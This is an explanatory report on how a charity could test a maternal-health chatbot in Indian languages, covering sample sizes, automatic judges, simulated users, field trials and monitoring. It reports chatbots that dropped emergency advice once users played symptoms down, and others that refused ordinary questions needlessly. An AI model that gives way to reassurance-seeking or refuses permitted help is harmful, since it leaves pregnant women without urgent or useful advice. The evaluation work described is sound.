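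Once a pilot begins, the charity can add women's own messages. It should ask for consent aloud, and a woman who refuses should still be able to use the chatbot. Tattle's *What is Tech4Dev?* (2026) reports that people sometimes send charity chatbots their phone number or Aadhaar number (India's national identity number) by accident, and describes software that masks these details. Masking the text does not disguise a voice, so other women should re-record the questions unless the original speaker agrees to share her recording.

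To record the questions, a coordinator could describe a situation and let each woman ask about it in her own words. Reading from a script would exclude women who cannot read and would remove the pauses that confuse speech recognition. If 43 women per language each record ten questions, the charity will have 430 recordings in each language. It should choose women of different ages, dialects and levels of schooling, and record some of them on cheap phones in noisy rooms.

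### Four scores for each reply

A single "safe" or "unsafe" label does not show whether users misunderstood a reply or whether a refusal was useless. The table shows scores for four possible replies to the question about iron tablets.

| Reply | Understood the question | Accurate | Harmful | Suitable amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tablet with food, and go to the health centre today if you faint or cannot keep water down | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
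| Stop the tablets until the baby is born | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Please see a doctor | Unclear | Nothing to check | Possibly, if she cannot go | No |
| A recipe for spinach and lentils | No | Yes | Not directly | No |

The recipe would pass a test that checked only for harmful content. The scores also point to different remedies, since poor comprehension calls for better speech recognition or a different model, while needless refusals may only require new instructions.

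Native speakers can judge whether a reply makes sense and suits local life, but few can check medical facts. In a pilot for Samiksha, people without specialist training found it hard to judge accuracy, so in the main study the researchers asked them how much they would trust the answer. Trust is a poor substitute for accuracy, because ASHAs trusted the friendliest chatbot most when it was wrong. A clinician who speaks Telugu needs to score accuracy and harm.

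Automatic judges, which are models that score other models' replies, cost far less than human raters. In Samiksha, people gave about 150,000 ratings and models gave more than a million. The human and automatic rankings had a correlation of only 0.27, where 1 means the same order. Automatic judges ranked GPT-5 first, while people who rated one answer at a time ranked it last of 14 models and found its answers wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India.

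The disagreement over GPT-5 is smaller than these rankings suggest. When people compared two answers side by side, they placed GPT-5 second. In the single-answer ratings, only 0.25 points on a three-point scale separated the best model from the worst, so small differences could change the order. Still, an automatic judge cannot replace the people who will use the service. Four automatic judges agreed with one another 92% of the time in side-by-side comparisons, but judges that share a preference for long, confident answers will agree even when they are wrong. Bhat and colleagues note that the high agreement matches Pariksha, a 2024 study of human and automatic ratings by some of the same researchers.

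### How many questions are enough

The charity wants to know whether the chatbot is more dangerous in Telugu than in Hindi. If the true rates of harmful replies are 10% and 5%, a small test could easily miss the difference. For two independent sets of questions, the number needed in each language is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 5% and 10%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 questions per language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used 500 prompts in each language for IndicSafe, which is enough for this comparison.

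Asking the same questions in both languages usually reduces the number of recordings needed, because some questions are hard in any language. Recording ten questions from each woman increases it, because a strong accent may spoil all of her recordings. If answers to the same woman's questions have a correlation of 0.05, the charity needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many recordings, or about 620.

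Suppose the charity finds harmful replies to 43 of 430 spoken questions in Telugu and 22 of 430 in Hindi. The difference is about five percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points if the recordings are independent. When testers type in correct transcripts of the Telugu recordings, the number of harmful replies falls to 26. The charity should therefore try different speech recognition software before replacing the model.

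Evaluators should also be careful when a test finds no harmful replies. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, it still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a harmful reply (0.99^300). No failures in 300 questions therefore rules out a rate much above 1%, but not 1% itself. For a test with no failures, dividing three by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of the highest harmful-reply rate that is still plausible.

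Emergencies need a separate test. If 1% of women's questions are urgent, a random set of 430 will contain only about four. The charity could add 300 urgent questions per language and report those results separately, since mixing them in would make emergencies look far more common than they are.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), published under the name of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, illustrates the danger of small samples. Its six sets of tests cover school and university knowledge in 16 languages, social bias (including caste), harmful requests, repeated attempts to make a model break its rules, Indian public life, and digital public services such as Aadhaar and the mobile payment system UPI. A model should refuse to help someone fake an Aadhaar check or write a phishing message about UPI, but it should explain how to enrol in Aadhaar or pay with UPI. The framework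 counts both harmful answers and needless refusals as mistakes, because needless refusals shut out the rural, elderly and first-time users who most need clear instructions.

This design is valuable, but the payment questions described come from fraudsters and people seeking ordinary instructions. A first-time user is more likely to ask whether a caller who wants her code is genuine.

The published trial tested five fairly small models, and most of its tests had only five questions per model. All five models refused all five harmful requests, but a model that complied with 45% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all five. On digital services, two models answered all five questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 14B answered one correctly. This was the only statistically significant gap between the best and worst models, and it was barely significant (p = 0.048).

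The scoring also raises doubts. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models being tested, judged the replies that simpler rules could not settle. It got none of the English knowledge questions right, though guessing would get a quarter of them. With so few questions, this could be bad luck, or the software may have misread its answers. The two leading models each score 80% on the overall index in the summary, but 83% and 77% in the results table. *Inspect India Evals* itself recommends at least 50 questions per test, but even 50 would be too few to tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%.

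### Testing the whole service

A test of the model alone misses mistakes in the software and staffing around it. The charity should send recordings to its real WhatsApp number from ordinary phones, both day and night, and check what a woman would hear in reply. It should also follow each urgent message until a nurse phones back. Some tests should continue a chat that someone else started, as happens when sisters share a phone.

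*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots through their WhatsApp numbers. One supports teachers and parents with children's hearing in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one decides who can safely join a breathing exercise programme in India. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users, sending up to ten messages per conversation. For each conversation, it was given a persona, such as a woman who can afford only maize and wheat flour, and a situation, such as bleeding in pregnancy. Another copy of the model scored the conversation against rules that local experts had set.

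The chatbots often recognised an emergency, then withdrew their advice when the user played it down. One user, 32 weeks pregnant, had felt her baby move less. When she added that she had felt a few movements and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot replied that this could be normal. A test with one question per conversation would have recorded only the correct first answer. User ratings would not reveal the problem either, because a frightened woman may well be grateful for reassurance.

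In Kenya, the chatbot at first kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine such situations. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all nine. One user tried six times to play down bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy, and the chatbot still told her to go to hospital.

The fix was less complete in South Africa. A parent described possible meningitis and asked whether a child could wait until morning. The revised chatbot refused seven times to say that waiting was safe, but never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon. The Indian chatbot wrongly accepted 4 of 18 people at first and none of 14 later. By the same reasoning as above, the true rate could still be as high as about 19%.

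Two of the worst faults in the Kenyan service lay outside the model, so better instructions to the model could not have fixed them. The service closed a conversation when a new mother with suspected high blood pressure replied politely to its warning. Another user wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, but the software had just returned her to the main menu, so neither the chatbot nor a nurse received the message.

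The chatbot also addressed a farmer as a new mother, because the testers had used a single WhatsApp contact for every persona and the service still had the previous persona in memory. Mittal and colleagues treated this as a fault in the test and separated the personas' memories. A family sharing one phone would create the same conditions, so later tests should include a shared contact on purpose.

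### Testing whether women understand and resist wrong answers

The next step is to test the answers with women like the intended users, including some who cannot read and some who have never used a chatbot. Each woman listens to several spoken answers about a fictional neighbour, then explains in her own words what the neighbour should do and when to go to hospital. A researcher notes whether the woman has missed a warning or misheard a dose.

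Some of the answers given to participants should be wrong, so that the charity can measure whether they trust correct answers and doubt wrong ones. Asking about a fictional neighbour reduces the risk that a participant will follow bad advice herself, and the researcher must correct every wrong answer before the participant leaves. Participants may become unusually suspicious if half the answers are wrong, so the charity might include two wrong answers in ten and recruit more women to compensate.

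The charity should compare women who can read with women who cannot, and first-time users with experienced ones. This would start to show whether low literacy itself makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. The charity could also play the same advice in a friendly voice and an official one, since the ASHAs were reacting to written messages in those styles.

### A field trial against existing help

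A chatbot can pass all these tests without improving women's health. To measure its effect on health, the charity could offer it to pregnant women at a randomly chosen half of the health centres and compare them with pregnant women at the other half. All the centres would keep their existing help, including ASHA visits and any free helpline, because comparing the chatbot with no help at all would exaggerate its value. Neighbours share phones and pass on advice, so randomising centres instead of individual women would make the comparison group less likely to receive the chatbot's advice.

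The main outcome might be whether women with danger signs reach a health facility in time. Clinic records omit women who stayed at home, so interviewers need to visit women in both groups, ask about danger signs and check any clinic visits they report against the records. Interviewers should also ask whether the women stopped taking iron tablets and why, so that the trial can detect harm as well as benefit.

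Suppose half of women with danger signs now reach a facility, and the charity hopes to raise this to 60%. By the earlier formula, the trial needs about 384 women with danger signs per group. If each centre has ten such women, and outcomes within a centre have a correlation of 0.05, the number rises to about 557. If one pregnant woman in ten develops danger signs, the charity must enrol about 5,600 pregnant women per group, or 11,000 in total. The PROMPTS trial in Kenya enrolled just over half that total, so it could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points.

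Few charities can run such a trial alone. Several services could share one, or a charity could measure a more common outcome, such as whether women keep taking iron. The charity would then have to acknowledge that its trial provides little evidence about emergencies.

### Monitoring after launch

Mittal and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the underlying model changes. The charity should also repeat them when it changes its speech recognition software, instructions or night staffing. Using the same questions each time makes the results comparable, and adding a few new ones each month covers new rumours and medicines.

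Clinicians also need to read a random sample of real conversations, including those that nobody flagged. Reading 300 a month in each language would give the charity a good chance of noticing a rise in harmful replies from 2% to 6%, but not from 2% to 3%. Staff can phone a smaller sample of women to ask what they understood and what they did. The charity should decide in advance which results would make it suspend a topic, because stopping becomes harder once thousands of women rely on the service.

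### Gaps in existing tests

No existing effort covers all eight steps. The table lists the main gaps for this chatbot, including those in the joint tests by government AI institutes.

| Effort | Main strength | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Inspect India Evals* | Counts needless refusals about identity and payments | Speech, users and an adequate sample |
| Samiksha (Bhat and colleagues) | Native speakers wrote the questions and rated the replies | Speech, follow-up questions and large-scale fact-checking |
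| Tattle's Hindi prompts for MLCommons | Experts drew on abuse they had encountered | Everyday advice and ratings of replies |
| Joint government tests | Used the same methods in ten languages | Health advice, speech and users |
| SIM-UT (Mittal and colleagues) | Tested working services over several messages | Real users and voice notes |

The charity can reuse some of this work. Samiksha has about 540 health questions per language, divided among nine themes. If the themes are similar in size, about 60 of the questions concern maternal health, far fewer than 430.

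### What companies promised in New Delhi

AI companies have promised to help fill these gaps through the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes two voluntary pledges: to publish anonymised information about how people use AI, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Indian companies Sarvam AI and Gnani AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that the minister who announced the pledges emphasised practical uses in healthcare, agriculture, education and public services.

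Reactions were mixed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that child safety and other dangers were missing from the official outcome.

Companies appear to have published little since then that would help a maternal health charity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief from July that cites the commitments, argues that English-only tests may underestimate what a model can do with knowledge available mainly in other languages. But it covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not wrong advice about a pregnancy.

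Anthropic's safety report of September 2026 covers more ordinary requests, but it combines the results for Hindi with those for six other languages. None of the signatories seems to have published separate safety results for a current model in Telugu, Swahili or Yoruba. They may have run such tests privately, but a charity choosing a model cannot use unpublished results.

Companies can also weaken voluntary promises. In July, a Future of Life Institute report concluded that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is a reason to check whether companies are keeping the language pledge, but it isn't evidence that they have broken it, since the pledge was only five months old at the time.

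### Cost and scarce reviewers

With 430 ordinary and 300 urgent questions, the charity has 730 replies to score in each language. If three native speakers each spend three minutes on a reply and a clinician spends five, one round takes about 170 hours per language, or a little over four weeks of full-time work for one person. Recording, travel and the study with listeners would add to this. The field trial would probably cost far more than everything else combined.

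Finding the right people may be harder than paying them. Very few clinicians may both speak a small language and have time to help, and the work can be distressing. Tattle's experts found the workshops on sexual crimes emotionally draining, and some accepted an offer of counselling. The project also ran short of time and money, so the experts did not review one another's prompts. A charity can save clinicians' time by first asking other native speakers to check whether answers address the question. Clinicians then need to assess only the relevant answers for medical accuracy.

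Automatic judges can help sort the replies, although they are often weakest in the languages where human reviewers are hardest to find. Suppose a judge flags 30 of the 430 Telugu replies as harmful and passes 400. Native speakers and a clinician then check all 30, along with a random 100 of the 400. If they find five harmful replies among the 100, the full 400 probably contain about 20. The charity has about 70% fewer replies to check and can still estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

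Giving a judge examples of human ratings can also improve it. When Bhat and colleagues did this with a judge built on Sarvam-M, its agreement with people rose by 80%, though from a low level. GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in that judge's ranking.

Simulated users also save time. A round of SIM-UT took a few hours, compared with an estimated several weeks or months by hand. Local experts compared the personas with real conversations. The researchers had to add resistance to the personas because simulated users tend to be too cooperative.

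Simulated users can be unrealistic. In the published conversation about bleeding, the supposed Kenyan user worries about wasting time at "A&E", has looked up her symptoms online and could take a taxi. A woman with a borrowed phone and no money for transport might send one unclear voice note and never reply. Simulations are good at finding faults before anyone gets hurt, but their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate among real women. The company that makes SIM-UT also helped to write the study, so independent testers should repeat it.

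### Disagreement about what counts as harm

In an essay on AI safety, Tattle criticises the assumption that safety means the same everywhere, and points out that most work on the subject comes from the Global North and concentrates on English. One example from its work on Hindi prompts is that MLCommons did not count facts about a crime as unsafe, but in India it is illegal to reveal the sex of an unborn baby. A maternal health chatbot will probably receive questions about this.

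Evaluators cannot rely on local law in every case either. Marital rape is not an offence in India, yet Tattle's experts included it because they considered it a serious harm. They also noticed that models sometimes answered questions about self-harm or domestic violence with foreign helplines. These replies would pass a standard safety test, though they are useless to a woman in Telangana.

Almost everyone agrees that a wrong dose or advice to ignore heavy bleeding is harmful, so a charity can start with clear medical harms like these. It should report results on contested subjects, such as contraception for unmarried women, separately and say who set the rules for judging those answers. Pregnant women should have a say in the rules, since a husband or mother-in-law may consider an answer harmful because it helps the woman who asked. When raters disagree, it is more honest to publish the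 split than to report only the majority view.

### Whether testing delays useful services

Strict tests could keep a helpful chatbot from women who have no other source of advice. If a service would prevent 20 serious harms a month and cause five, delaying it by three months would result in a net 45 more harms. If testing cuts the harms it causes from five to two a month, making up for the delay would take 15 months after launch. But if the service would prevent only four harms a month, launching it untested would cause one more harm a month than it prevents.

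Nobody knows before a field trial which case applies, so the objection is a better argument for a gradual launch than for skipping tests. The charity could spend a few weeks on the first five steps, then open the service to a few hundred women while nurses check every reply before it is sent. At first, the chatbot could answer questions about appointments and common side effects and leave questions about doses to nurses. The field trial can take place as the service expands, using health centres that don't have it yet as the comparison group. The case against delay is strongest where the chatbot would only replace a worse one that women already use.

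### Who should pay and who should see the results

Model developers should pay for basic tests in the languages in which they offer their products. They earn money from the models, have promised to improve this testing, and can spread the cost over many customers. When funders give a charity a grant to build a service, the grant should also pay for testing that service. Governments have reason to support tests in languages with too few paying customers, and health ministries have reason to help fund field trials of services they may adopt.

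A company that pays for a test should not choose who runs it or decide whether to publish the results. Bhatia and colleagues call for evaluators who are independent of AI companies, and suggest that government AI safety institutes could help set up such a system. They also want companies to stop threatening independent researchers with legal action, publish the results of internal tests, and tell contributing communities what has improved. A shared fund run by an institute or a university could keep companies that pay for tests from influencing the results.

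Charities need results for each language, model version and type of failure, along with the number of questions tested. An average for "Indian languages" would not help a charity choose a model for Telugu speakers. Part of the question set should stay secret so that developers cannot train their models on it. Bhat and colleagues mostly tested openly available models to keep their questions from leaking. Women's original messages and recordings should also stay private.

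If testers find a dangerous fault in a running service, they should tell its operator immediately and publish the details once the operator has fixed it. Testers should also send ASHAs and health centres a short summary of the questions the chatbot handles badly. They could send the women who contributed their voices a voice note with the main results and the name of a person to ask instead of the chatbot.
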